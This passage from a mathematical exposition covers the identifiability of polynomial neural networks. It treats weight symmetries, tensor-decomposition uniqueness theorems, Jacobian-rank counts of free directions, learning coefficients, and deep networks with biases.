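The method works because M₁⁻¹M₂ = (W^T D₁ W)⁻¹(W^T D₂ W) = W⁻¹(D₁⁻¹D₂)W. The columns of W⁻¹ are therefore eigenvectors of M₁⁻¹M₂, and the eigenvalues are the ratios of each neuron's two output weights, here 1/1 and 2/1. Eigenvectors have no fixed order or length, which corresponds exactly to the trivial symmetries. Once we have the input vectors, we can solve M₁ and M₂ for the output vectors.

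If both output vectors had been (1, 1), M₁⁻¹M₂ would have been the identity matrix. Every vector is an eigenvector of the identity, so any basis would have satisfied the calculation, which is the freedom of a cluster.

With more than two outputs, we can replace M₁ and M₂ with two random combinations of the matrices M_k. If there are fewer neurons than inputs, M₁ has no inverse, but we can first restrict both matrices to the space that the neurons span, which is the column space of a random combination.

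### Output vectors that are almost parallel

In exact arithmetic, any angle between the output vectors is enough to fix the neurons, but in practice a small angle leaves them poorly determined. For example, two neurons could have input vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output vectors (1, 1) and (1, 1 + ε). If we rotate the input vectors by an angle θ and keep the output weights, the first output doesn't change. The second becomes |x|² + ε(w₂·x)², where w₂ is the rotated second input vector, and differs from its old value by at most ε·|sin θ|·|x|². With ε = 0.01, even a quarter turn changes the second output by no more than one per cent of |x|², so errors of that size in the data make it hard to determine θ.

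The same problem appears in the eigenvector calculation, where M₁ is the identity and M₂ is diagonal with entries 1 and 1 + ε. If estimation errors change both off-diagonal entries of M₂ from 0 to 0.005, the eigenvectors turn by 0.3 degrees when ε = 1 and by 22.5 degrees when ε = 0.01. So even in a layer with many outputs, the angles between the squared neurons' output vectors are worth checking before interpreting individual neurons.

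### More neurons than inputs

The parallel-output rule requires linearly independent input vectors, so it doesn't apply when there are more neurons than inputs. Adding outputs can then fail to fix the neurons. The squares of any three pairwise non-parallel linear functions of x₁ and x₂ span all quadratic forms in those variables, a space of dimension 3. So in a layer with two inputs and three squared neurons, we can replace the input vectors with any three pairwise non-parallel vectors and keep the same function by adjusting the output weights, however many outputs there are.

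Results for wider layers come from tensor theory. The K matrices M_k stack into a tensor with three indices, to which each neuron contributes a term with entries a_ik·w_ij·w_il. For the activation z^d, the tensor has d + 1 indices, one for the output and d for the inputs, and a neuron's term is the product of its output vector and d copies of its input vector. Usevich and colleagues prove that a layer's weights are unique, up to the trivial symmetries, exactly when the tensor's decomposition into these terms is unique.

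Kruskal's classical uniqueness theorem uses the Kruskal rank of a set of vectors, which is the largest number k such that every k of them are linearly independent. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have ordinary rank 2 and Kruskal rank 2. The vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) also have ordinary rank 2, but their Kruskal rank is only 1 because two of them are parallel.

Kruskal's theorem, in its version for s indices, says that a decomposition into m terms is unique if the Kruskal ranks of its s sets of vectors add up to at least 2m + s − 1. In a network, the input vectors count d times and the output vectors once. With Kruskal ranks k_W ≥ 2 and k_U ≥ 1, the condition is k_U + d·k_W ≥ 2m + d, or

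d ≥ (2m − k_U)/(k_W − 1).

For squared neurons with linearly independent input vectors, k_W = m and the condition reduces to k_U ≥ 2, which means that no two output vectors are parallel. This gives a second proof that a layer meeting both conditions is unique. Kruskal's theorem does not describe the symmetries within a cluster, which require the derivation with the blocks of A.

Computing a Kruskal rank means checking many subsets of the vectors. Generic weights spare us the work, because their Kruskal rank is the smaller of the number of vectors and their length. With n inputs, Usevich and colleagues obtain a condition on the sizes alone:

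d ≥ (2m − min(m, K))/(min(m, n) − 1).

A hidden layer four times as wide as the input, a common proportion in language models, fails this condition at degrees 2, 3 and 4. With m = 4n, the right-hand side is smallest when there are at least 4n outputs, and even then it is 4n/(n − 1), which is more than 4. The condition is only sufficient, so failing it doesn't show that the neurons can mix.

Usevich and colleagues say that their bound is not the best possible. For networks with squared neurons that narrow to a bottleneck of n neurons and then widen again, they give a weaker condition, that later hidden layers have at most n(n − 1)/2 neurons. A width of 4n satisfies it when n ≥ 9. The condition relies on a result from Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, which studies stacks of symmetric matrices because they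 are used in signal processing to separate mixed signals.

When the layer has at least as many outputs as neurons, counting dimensions explains the number n(n − 1)/2. The matrices M_k then generically span the same space as the m rank-one matrices w_i·w_i^T. Finding the neurons means finding the rank-one matrices in this space, and the neurons are unique if it contains no other rank-one matrices. Symmetric n×n matrices form a space of dimension n(n+1)/2, and those of rank one form a set of dimension n. A space of dimension m should therefore contain no extra rank-one matrices as long as m + n ≤ n(n+1)/2, or equivalently m ≤ n(n − 1)/2. Uniqueness sometimes holds slightly beyond this bound. According to *On the number of Waring decompositions for a generic polynomial vector* (2016), four general quadratic forms in three variables determine four neurons, although n(n − 1)/2 is only 3.

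The requirement of at least as many outputs as neurons matters. Layers that widen after a bottleneck meet it, but a layer that expands to 4n neurons and then returns to n outputs does not. Domanov and De Lathauwer have separate bounds for layers with fewer outputs than neurons. For squared neurons and 512 inputs, the formulas guarantee generic uniqueness up to these widths:

| Outputs | Neurons allowed by the Kruskal condition | Neurons allowed by Domanov and De Lathauwer |
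|---|---|---|
| 512 | 767 | 991 |
| 1601 | 1022 | 2048 |
| 2048 | 1022 | 2488 |

A layer with 512 inputs and 2048 squared neurons is therefore provably unique for generic weights if it has at least 1601 outputs. With 512 outputs, 2048 neurons are about twice as many as the theorems cover. With n inputs and n outputs, the theorems cover fewer than 2n neurons, so they leave the question open for the usual fourfold expansion.

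### One output and degree 3 or more

A higher degree can take the place of additional outputs. Consider the matrix of second derivatives of f. For a squared layer with one output, this matrix is 2M at every input, so it contains nothing new. For cubed neurons it depends on the input c at which we evaluate it:

H(c) = 6a₁(w₁·c)·w₁w₁^T + … + 6a_m(w_m·c)·w_m·w_m^T.

Evaluating H at several inputs gives several matrices with the same neurons, just as several squared outputs do. The output vector of neuron i is then a_i·w_i, up to a constant factor. Two of these output vectors are parallel only if the neurons' input vectors are, so linearly independent cubed neurons can never mix.

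The function f = x₁³ + (x₁ + x₂)³, for example, has the neurons (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its second derivatives at the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) are

H(1, 0) = 6·[[2, 1], [1, 1]] and H(1, 1) = 6·[[3, 2], [2, 2]],

which are 6M₁ and 6M₂ from the calculation with two outputs. The same eigenvectors recover the neurons. For degrees above 3, derivatives of order d − 2 reduce the problem to squared neurons in the same way.

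When the neurons outnumber the inputs, a large enough degree still fixes them, even for weights that are not generic. This is because the d-th powers of k pairwise non-parallel linear functions are linearly independent whenever d ≥ k − 1. Suppose that some combination of the powers is zero. For each j ≠ i, we differentiate once along a direction that is perpendicular to w_j but not to w_i, which removes the term (w_j·x)^d. After these k − 1 derivatives, only the term of neuron i is left, and it is zero only if its coefficient is zero.

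Two networks with m neurons each involve at most 2m directions. If they compute the same function and d ≥ 2m − 1, the dth powers of the corresponding linear forms are linearly independent, so the terms in each direction must cancel separately. Every neuron in the first network then matches exactly one neuron in the second, provided that no two input vectors in the first are parallel and no output weight is zero. The Kruskal condition gives the same threshold. Without these two conditions on the first network, uniqueness fails at any degree, since parallel neurons can merge into one and leave a neuron unused.

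A degree of 2m − 1 is very high for wide layers. For generic weights much less is enough, because algebraists have long studied how to write a polynomial as a sum of powers of linear functions, which they call a Waring decomposition. Arjevani and colleagues apply their results to a layer with one output and degree d ≥ 3. For generic weights, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries if the number of neurons is below a limit, with three exceptions. The underlying theorem, which Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, completed by settling the cubic case, puts the limit at

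m < C(n + d − 1, d)/n,

where C(n + d − 1, d) is the binomial coefficient that counts the coefficients of a homogeneous polynomial of degree d in n variables. Each neuron has n free numbers left after rescaling, so the condition says that the network has fewer free weights than the polynomial has coefficients.

For ten inputs and one output, this allows much wider layers than Kruskal's theorem:

| Degree | Neurons allowed by the Kruskal condition | Neurons allowed by the sum-of-powers theorem |
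|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 21 |
| 4 | 18 | 71 |
| 5 | 23 | 200 |

A layer of 4n cubed neurons is below the limit when there are at least 21 inputs. The result also holds for any number of outputs, because a single output with generic weights determines the input vectors, and the other outputs then determine their own weights.

The theorem concerns complex numbers, but it also covers real networks. Real weights are also complex weights, so if no other complex weights give the same function, no other real weights do. *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms* (2016) states the result for both real and complex numbers.

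The three exceptions, written as (degree, inputs, neurons), are (6, 3, 9), (4, 4, 8) and (3, 6, 9). In each, the number of neurons is the largest below the limit, and a generic function has exactly two decompositions. These architectures are therefore finitely identifiable, but not identifiable. In the first case, each neuron's input weight vector gives a point in the projective plane, where only the vector's direction counts. Exactly one cubic curve passes through nine general points, and the second set of nine neurons lies on the same curve as the first. The case (3, 6, 9) was missing from earlier lists. Chiantini and colleagues found it by computer search and later learned that Ranestad and Voisin had already proved it.

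The exceptions may matter less for networks with real weights, because the second decomposition can contain complex neurons, which such networks cannot use. *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms* states that it is unknown how many of the alternatives are real.

The limit printed by Arjevani and colleagues is too high in four small cases. They define it as the smallest width at which the functions that the network can compute have positive volume among all polynomials of the right degree. This usually equals the formula, rounded up, but it is one higher for degree 4 with three, four or five inputs and for degree 3 with five inputs. Their proposition therefore also includes networks with 5, 9, 14 and 7 neurons in these cases, which the theorem of Chiantini and colleagues does not cover. Uniqueness fails at these widths. For example, five fourth-power neurons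 with three inputs have 15 free weights after rescaling, and a polynomial of degree 4 in three variables has 15 coefficients. But the functions that these networks compute have zero volume, so they fill at most 14 dimensions, and the weights can change in at least one direction without changing the function.

If C(n + d − 1, d)/n is a whole number and the layer has exactly that many neurons, the neurons are rarely unique. *Waring decompositions and identifiability via Bertini and Macaulay2 software* (2018) lists the only cases where they are: two inputs with any odd degree d and (d + 1)/2 neurons, three inputs with degree 5 and seven neurons, and four inputs with degree 3 and five neurons. In wider layers, the weights can vary continuously in ways other than rescaling without changing the output.

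### Activations that mix several powers

With an activation that combines several powers, such as σ(z) = z³ + z², rescaling is no longer a symmetry, because σ(2z) = 8z³ + 4z² is not a multiple of σ(z). *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) covers networks with one hidden layer and no biases. It shows that applying almost any polynomial activation of sufficiently high degree to different linear functions gives linearly independent polynomials, which is the same kind of argument as the one for d ≥ 2m − 1. Reordering the neurons is then the only symmetry left, unless a neuron has zero input or output weights or two neurons have the same input vector.

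The high degree these results require limits their practical use. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) gives the bound 10D² − 9D + 4 for a network with one hidden layer, where D is the number of inputs or the number of neurons, whichever is larger. For ten inputs and ten neurons, this is degree 914. An activation that is a single power needs degree 19 for the corresponding guarantee about individual weights, and degree 3 is enough if the weights are generic.

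## Counting the free directions, and networks too wide for their degree

The uniqueness theorems leave some layers undecided, such as a squared layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2048 neurons. For any architecture, however, a short computation gives the number of independent ways to change the weights gradually without changing the function:

1. Draw random weights, and draw as many random inputs as the network has weights.
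2. Compute the derivative of every output at every input with respect to every weight. Arrange the derivatives in a matrix J, the Jacobian, with one column per weight and one row per pair of an input and an output.
3. Compute the rank of J and subtract it from the number of weights.

The result is the dimension of the fiber at these weights, which is the number of free directions. These always include one rescaling per hidden neuron. If there are more free directions than hidden neurons, neurons can mix.

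A small change v in the weights changes the outputs by Jv, up to second-order terms, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights. If Jv = 0, the outputs stay the same to first order. The number of linearly independent changes with this property is the number of weights minus the rank of J.

At generic weights, these changes extend to paths along which the function stays exactly the same. J has rank at least r when some r×r submatrix has a nonzero determinant. Such a determinant is a polynomial in the weights, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of measure zero. Let R be the highest rank J reaches anywhere. Then J has rank R at all generic weights and at all weights close to them. By the constant rank theorem, there are local coordinates in which the function depends on only R of the P coordinates. Changing the other P − R coordinates moves the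 weights along the fiber.

Using as many random inputs as there are weights is enough, because each new input raises the rank until the rank reaches its final value. If a weight change v looks free at the inputs used so far but alters the function to first order, its first-order effect is a nonzero polynomial in x. That polynomial is nonzero at almost every x, so the effect shows up at the next random input.

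If J has rank P minus the number of hidden neurons at even one setting of the weights, then generic weights of that architecture have no continuous freedom except rescaling. *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (Graziani, 2026) uses this test to rule out any other continuous freedom at generic weights in a series of deep networks.

### Three small layers

Take three inputs, one output and two squared neurons with w₁ = (1, 0, 0), w₂ = (0, 1, 0) and output weights 1. Each column of J contains the values of one function of x, where w_ij is the weight from input j to neuron i:

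| Weight | a₁ | w_11 | w_12 | w_13 | a₂ | w_21 | w_22 | w_23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column | x₁² | 2x₁² | 2x₁x₂ | 2x₁x₃ | x₂² | 2x₁x₂ | 2x₂² | 2x₂x₃ |

The eight columns of the table contain only five different functions, apart from constant factors, so the rank is 5 and there are three free directions. The columns of a₁ and w_11 are multiples of each other, which gives the rescaling of neuron 1, and those of a₂ and w_22 give the rescaling of neuron 2. The third direction is the rotation, which raises one of w_12 and w_21 and lowers the other by the same small amount. It leaves the function unchanged to first order because the columns of these two weights are identical.

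If the same hidden layer has a second output, with output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the column of w_12 contains 2x₁x₂ for both outputs, while the column of w_21 contains 2x₁x₂ for one output and −2x₁x₂ for the other, so the columns are no longer multiples of each other. The network has ten weights and J has rank 8, so the two rescalings are the only free directions left. Usevich and colleagues state that, for networks of any depth, an architecture is finitely identifiable exactly when the rank of J at generic weights equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons.

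A layer with two inputs, one output and three quartic neurons (d = 4) has nine weights. A homogeneous polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has only five coefficients, so the rank cannot exceed 5. The rank is 5 whenever no two input weight vectors are parallel and no output weight is zero. That leaves four free directions, three of which are rescalings.

To find the other one, place the neurons at angles θ, θ + 60° and θ + 120°, with length 1 and output weight 1. For an input of length |x| at angle φ, a neuron at angle α contributes |x|⁴cos⁴(φ − α), and

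cos⁴t = (3 + 4cos 2t + cos 4t)/8.

Across the three neurons, the angles 2t are 120 degrees apart and the angles 4t are 240 degrees apart. In both cases the three cosines are equally spaced around the circle and add up to zero. Only the constant 3/8 remains, three times over:

f(x) = (9/8)(x₁² + x₂²)² for every θ.

The three neurons can only turn together. If one keeps its direction, the other two cannot turn either, because any two non-parallel quartic neurons are fixed up to rescaling. Other generic weights in this layer also have exactly one free direction besides the rescalings, but their neurons usually turn at different rates.

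### How many neurons are too many

The rank of any layer with n inputs, m neurons, K outputs and activation z^d is at most m(n + K − 1), because each neuron has n + K weights and rescaling makes one of them redundant. The rank is also at most K·C(n + d − 1, d), the number of coefficients in the K output polynomials.

| Layer | Weights | Limit from neurons | Limit from coefficients | Rank | Free directions |
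|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 inputs, 2 squared neurons, 1 output | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 inputs, 2 squared neurons, 2 outputs | 10 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 inputs, 3 quartic neurons, 1 output | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The rank of the single-output squared layer stays below both limits because of its O(p,q) symmetry. For m ≤ n the rank is mn − m(m − 1)/2, which leaves m(m + 1)/2 free directions. The quartic layer's free direction comes instead from its polynomial having too few coefficients to determine the neurons.

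For one output and degree d ≥ 3, the Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem gives the rank at generic weights. The rank is the smaller of mn and C(n + d − 1, d), except in four small cases, where it is one lower. Arjevani and colleagues use the same theorem to find the width at which the functions first have positive volume, and the four exceptions are the cases where that width is higher than the usual formula gives. Outside these cases, once mn is greater than C(n + d − 1, d), there are mn − C(n + d − 1, d) free directions besides rescaling.

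The smallest widths at which neurons can mix are:

| Inputs | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 23 | 72 | 201 |
| 512 | 43,948 | 5,658,177 | 583,923,790 |

The entry for three inputs and degree 4 is one of the four exceptions. Every entry would be 2 for squared neurons with one output. A single-output layer of cubed neurons with many inputs therefore has no continuous mixing at any common width.

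A layer wide enough for its neurons to mix may still be unable to compute every polynomial of its degree d. Arjevani and colleagues report that with two inputs, computing them all takes d neurons, although mixing starts at about half that number. For any number of inputs, a layer can compute them all if it is twice as wide as the narrowest layer whose functions form a set of positive volume.

With several outputs, the two limits still show when mixing is unavoidable. For squared neurons with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, mixing is unavoidable once the layer has 65,729 neurons, far more than the 2048 of a fourfold expansion. The limits therefore don't settle whether neurons in the 2048-neuron layer can mix. Finding that J has rank 2,095,104 at one setting of the weights would prove that generic weights allow no continuous mixing. But the layer has about 2.1 million weights, so computing with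 J takes a great deal of time and memory.

A test on a smaller copy of a layer, say with eight inputs, can find mixing that may not exist in the full-sized layer. With n inputs, n outputs and 4n squared neurons, the neurons' limit m(n + K − 1) is 4n(2n − 1), and the number of coefficients is n²(n + 1)/2. For n up to 14, the number of coefficients is below the limit, so the neurons can always mix. From n = 15 on, the coefficients exceed the limit, and this argument no longer applies.

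### When the count misleads

With too few inputs, the count of free directions is too high. For the first layer in the table, four inputs give J only four rows, so its rank is at most 4 and the count is at least four instead of three. Real data can cause the same error no matter how many examples there are. If x₃ is zero in every example, the rank is 3 and the count is five. Two of these five directions change w_13 and w_23, which affects the function only on inputs with nonzero x₃. Random inputs avoid this problem.

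Rounding is harder to deal with. A computer finds the rank by computing the singular values of J, which measure how strongly J responds to different directions of change, and counting those above some tolerance. Two squared neurons with output vectors (1, 1) and (1, 1 + ε) can almost rotate when ε is small. The corresponding singular value shrinks in proportion to ε, so when ε is one in a million it may fall below the tolerance, and the count of free directions then includes a rotation that is not exactly free. That count may be more useful in practice, but it depends on the tolerance, so it is better to check the whole list of singular values for a clear gap.

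The scale of the weights also affects this list. Rescaling a squared neuron by c = 1000 makes the columns of J for its output weights a million times larger and the columns for its input weights a thousand times smaller. Rescaling every neuron before computing J, so that its input and output weights have similar lengths, avoids this.

Training can also end at special weights, where the rank is below R. The extra directions may be genuine. If both output vectors in the two-output layer are (1, 1), the columns of w_12 and w_21 coincide again, the rank falls from 8 to 7, and the neurons can rotate. In other cases the extra directions exist only to first order. Let two squared neurons with one output both have the input vector (1, 0, 0) and output weight 1. J has rank 3, which suggests five free directions, but the fiber near these weights has only three dimensions. The other two directions move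 the neurons apart. Moving them to (1, t, 0) and (1, −t, 0), for example, gives

(x₁ + tx₂)² + (x₁ − tx₂)² = 2x₁² + 2t²x₂².

The function changes in proportion to t², so first derivatives miss the change. It is therefore worth computing the rank at random weights as well as at the trained ones, and testing any extra directions with a small finite step.

Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) show in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* that, for very high degrees, the rank drops exactly when some hidden neuron has zero input or output weights, or when two neurons in the same layer have parallel input vectors. In all these cases we can remove a neuron without changing the function. For one hidden layer, the proof requires a degree above 9D(D − 1), where D is the larger of the number of neurons and the number of outputs. With ten neurons and at most ten outputs, the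 degree must exceed 810. The result does not extend to squares, because the layer whose two output vectors are both (1, 1) has a lower rank even though both of its neurons are needed.

Finally, a rank test cannot rule out separate weight settings that compute the same function but cannot be gradually changed into one another while preserving it. The three exceptional architectures pass the test, even though a generic function has exactly two decompositions in each. Graziani gives a deeper example, with two inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers of two squared neurons each. The network computes u² and v², where u = x₁² + x₂² and v = x₁² − x₂². In one setting of the weights, the first hidden layer computes x₁² and x₂², which the next layer combines into u and v before squaring them. In another, the first layer computes (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², which the next layer combines into u and 2x₁x₂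 before squaring them. The outputs are then u² and u² − (2x₁x₂)² = v².

Graziani shows that, with complex weights allowed, there are three such settings up to reordering and rescaling. The third combines v with 2x₁x₂ and has no real version. J has rank 8 at all three, the highest possible for this network, so the only free directions are the four rescalings. The same can happen in a shallow network. For three inputs and 14 neurons of degree 8, generic weights are unique, but Graziani cites a polynomial computed by two sets of 14 neurons with no neuron in common.

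### What the learning coefficient adds

At special weights, the rank does not distinguish a direction that changes the function slowly from one that never changes it. Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with many equivalent weights, separates the two with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) defines λ using the volume of weights that lie near a given minimizer of the loss and have loss at most ε above the minimum. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε).

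If the loss is w² for a single weight w, then w² ≤ ε holds on an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At generic weights the loss grows quadratically in R directions and stays constant in the free directions, which add nothing to λ, so λ = R/2. For the three layers in the table, this gives 5/2, 4 and 5/2.

The coefficient λ matters for Bayesian learning because the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to N data points contains the term λ log N. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller λ receives more of the posterior probability as N grows. Gradient descent need not favor the solution with the smaller λ.

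*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) computes λ for networks with power activations, assuming that the polynomial's coefficients have Gaussian noise and the weights lie in a bounded region. If J has rank R at all real weights in the fiber within that region, then λ = R/2 with no logarithmic factor, however many separate alternatives the fiber contains. For the network that computes u² and v², λ is 4, the same as for a generic function.

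The result changes if the rank is lower at some point of the fiber. Suppose the architecture is finitely identifiable and J has rank r < R at some weights inside the region, even though every weight matrix has full rank, no neuron is inactive and no two neurons in a layer have parallel input vectors. Graziani proves that λ is then at most (R + r)/4, which is less than R/2. In r directions the function changes at first order, and each contributes 1/2 to λ. In the other R − r directions it changes at second order or more slowly, so the loss grows no faster than a fourth power and each contributes at most 1/4. Therefore λ is at most r/2 + (R − r)/4 = (R + r)/4.

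Graziani's theorem excludes parallel neurons, but the same arithmetic works for the two coinciding squared neurons. Three directions contribute 1/2 each, and the two that move the neurons apart contribute 1/4 each, so λ is 2 near these weights, compared with 5/2 at generic weights. Half the rank would give 3/2, which is too low. Kohn and colleagues note that λ is half the rank if the quadratic approximation of the loss is exact, and here it is not. For two-output neurons with equal output vectors, the weights can move along all three free directions without changing the loss. The loss grows quadratically in the other seven, so λ is 7/2 instead of 4.

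For squared layers with one hidden layer, Cullen and colleagues give the formula λ = m(n + K − 1)/2 when this is below half the number of coefficients. Their stated assumptions include generic weights and a rank that reaches the limit set by the neurons. With one output and at least two neurons, the rank never reaches that limit. For example, with one output, two neurons and three inputs, the formula would give 3, but the true value is 5/2. Their application, a network that learns addition modulo a prime, has many outputs rather than one.

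At the zero function the coefficient can be much smaller. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) covers polynomial activations only in this case, where the function to be learned needs no hidden neurons. For the activation z^d, if m is at most the number of coefficients C(n + d − 1, d), the upper bound is the smaller of mK/2 and mn/(2d). The first value comes from making the mK output weights small, which contribute 1/2 each, and the second from making the mn input weights small, which contribute 1/(2d) each. For two squared neurons with three inputs and one output, the bound is 1.

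For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by drawing random weights near a solution. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, checked such estimates against exact values. Their algorithm handles models with two parameters, so they used networks with the same 2×2 weight matrix in every layer, with entries that depend on two numbers. At the point where all weights are zero, squared networks with one to five weight matrices have λ = 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. Each value is 3/4 divided by the degree of the network's function in the matrix entries (1, 3, 7, 15 and 31). The sampling estimates were too low in every case, by 9.7 per cent with one matrix and by 75.2 per cent with five. The paper used a single sampler setting, and such estimates are sensitive to this choice.

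## Biases, several layers and skip connections

A squared neuron with a bias b contributes a(w·x + b)² to the output. The bias acts like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. If x̃ = (x, 1) and w̃ = (w, b), then w·x + b = w̃·x̃, so a layer with n inputs and biases is a layer with n + 1 inputs and no biases. Algebraists call this step homogenization, because it gives every term of the polynomial the same degree. For example, x₁² + 2x₁ + 1 becomes x₁² + 2x₁t + t², where t is the extra input, and setting t = 1 recovers the original.

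### Biases mix along with the weights

With one output, the function is now x̃^T M̃ x̃, where M̃ is a symmetric matrix with n + 1 rows. The network (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 2)² + 5, which has an output bias of 5, gives

M̃ = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, −2], [1, −2, 10]].

The top-left 2×2 block is the matrix M of the network without biases. The bottom-right corner is the constant, 1² + 2² + 5 = 10, and the entries above it are half the coefficients of the linear terms 2x₁ − 4x₂. In general, the entries above the corner form the sum of the vectors a_i·b_i·w_i, and the corner is the sum of a_i·b_i² plus the output bias c.

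The matrices Q in O(p,q) now act on the extended weight vectors, so they mix the biases in the same way as the weights. Rotating the two neurons by 45 degrees gives

½(x₁ + x₂ − 1)² + ½(x₂ − x₁ − 3)² + 5,

which is the same function. The biases have changed from 1 and −2 to −1/√2 and −3/√2, so the function does not determine the bias of a single neuron either.

The output bias c is still 5. It can never change when the vectors w_i are linearly independent and no output weight a_i is zero. The gradient of the function is the sum of the vectors 2a_i(w_i·x + b_i)w_i, so under these conditions it is zero only where every w_i·x + b_i is zero. Such points exist because the w_i are independent. Every neuron contributes zero there, so the function determines c as its value at those points.

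With more neurons than inputs, this argument fails. For one input and two neurons,

(x + β)² + (x − β)² + 2 − 2β² = 2x² + 2

for every β. The output bias is 2 if β = 0 and 0 if β = 1. Rotating the extended weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives a third version, (√2·x)² + (√2)², in which the second neuron has no input weight and only adds a constant.

If more outputs or a higher degree d determine the neurons' weights, the biases are usually determined too. The terms of degree d in the output contain no biases, so we can find the weights from them first. The terms of degree d − 1 sum to Σ_i d·b_i·a_i(w_i·x)^(d−1). If the polynomials a_i(w_i·x)^(d−1) are linearly independent, their coefficients d·b_i determine the biases. For squared neurons, it is enough that the input vectors w_i are linearly independent and no output vector a_i is zero.

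### Deep networks, one block at a time

A deep network with power activations alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and raising each entry to a power. Two consecutive weight matrices and the activation between them form a block, which is a network with one hidden layer. If the neurons in a block can mix without changing the block's output, they can also mix without changing the deep network's output, because the later layers receive the same numbers.

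The converse is harder to prove, because a deep network could have freedom that involves several layers at once even if no single block has any. The localization theorem of Usevich and colleagues shows that the network is finitely identifiable, and so has no continuous freedom, if every block is finitely identifiable after its number of inputs is reduced. The reduced number is the smallest width of any layer up to and including the block's input layer.

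The reduction matters after a narrow layer. In a network of squared neurons with widths 100, 10, 40, 50 and 50, from inputs to outputs, the last block has 40 inputs, 50 neurons and 50 outputs, and its neurons are unique for generic weights. But the theorem's condition is about a block with only 10 inputs, because the 40 activations are functions of 10 numbers. With 10 inputs, the 50 neurons have 50·59 = 2950 weights left after rescaling, while the outputs have only 50·55 = 2750 coefficients, so the neurons can mix. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the deep network, which may still be identifiable.

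The proof uses the Jacobian test, which needs only one setting of the weights where the rank is as high as rescaling allows. The smallest case has two inputs, two hidden layers of two squared neurons and two outputs. The second hidden layer squares two numbers, q₁ and q₂, which are quadratic polynomials in x₁ and x₂. Suppose first that their six coefficients are free parameters instead of functions of the earlier weights. Together with the four output weights, this gives ten parameters. Rescaling q₁ and q₂ accounts for two of them, so the rank can be at most 8.

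Now choose polynomials without a cross term, q_i = v_i1·x₁² + v_i2·x₂². The possible changes fall into two groups that do not interfere:

1. Changing the output weights, or the coefficients of x₁² and x₂² in q₁ and q₂, affects only the coefficients of x₁⁴, x₁²x₂² and x₂⁴ in the outputs. If we write z₁ = x₁² and z₂ = x₂², these changes are exactly the weight changes of a single block with inputs z₁ and z₂. That block is finitely identifiable, so the rank is 8 − 2 = 6.
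2. Adding a term x₁x₂ to q₁ or q₂ affects only the coefficients of x₁³x₂ and x₁x₂³. This gives rank 2.

The total is 8, the maximum. In a larger network, the inputs z_j are x₁^R, x₂^R and so on, where R is the product of the degrees of the earlier activations. The earlier layers can compute s such powers only if each layer has at least s neurons, one for each power, which is why the theorem reduces the number of inputs.

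So at generic weights, the only small changes to q₁, q₂ and the output weights that preserve the output are rescalings. The same argument applies to the network that computes q₁ and q₂, and so on down to the first layer. The only free directions left are the rescalings, one per hidden neuron.

### Which shapes the theorem covers

Squared activations are enough for finite identifiability if the widths never increase from one layer to the next, the last hidden layer has at least two neurons, and there are at least two outputs. With one output, the last activation needs degree 3 or more, because with squares the neurons of the last hidden layer can be mixed as in a shallow network. This result settled a conjecture about networks with non-increasing widths.

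For a network that narrows to a bottleneck of n neurons and then widens again, Usevich and colleagues apply the Kruskal condition to the blocks. Squared activations suffice up to and including the bottleneck. Under this condition, each later hidden layer of degree d can have at most d(n − 1) neurons, however far it is from the bottleneck. A bottleneck of 10 neurons allows 18 squared or 27 cubed neurons per layer, and the sharper uniqueness theorem for squares raises the limit of 18 to 45.

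If every layer before the output has at least two neurons, an activation degree of at least 2m − 1 in each hidden layer of m neurons is enough. The earlier bound grew with the square of the width.

In every network with unique weights, the activations in each hidden layer must also be linearly independent as functions of the input. Otherwise the next layer can compute the same outputs without one of the neurons. If that neuron's input weights are then set to zero, its output weights can take any value. For example, a squared layer with more than n(n + 1)/2 neurons after a layer of n neurons always violates the condition.

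In a deep network, biases can be replaced by adding a neuron to each hidden layer that always outputs 1 to the next layer. The enlarged network has no biases, but some of its weights are fixed at 0 or 1. The weight settings that meet this constraint form a set of measure zero, so statements about generic weights need not hold for them. Usevich and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds if every reduced block, with one input and one neuron added, is finitely identifiable. The sufficient degree for a layer of m neurons rises from 2m − 1 to 2m + 1, but degree 2 is still enough for networks with non-increasing widths and at least two outputs.

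### Two deep networks with unique blocks and the same function

The theorem promises only finite identifiability, so it leaves room for separate alternatives. An example from Usevich and colleagues shows that such alternatives exist for special weights. It is the function

((x₁² + x₂²)², (x₁² − x₂²)²),

which already served to show what the Jacobian test can miss. The two networks that compute it have these weight matrices:

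| | First matrix | Second matrix | Third matrix |
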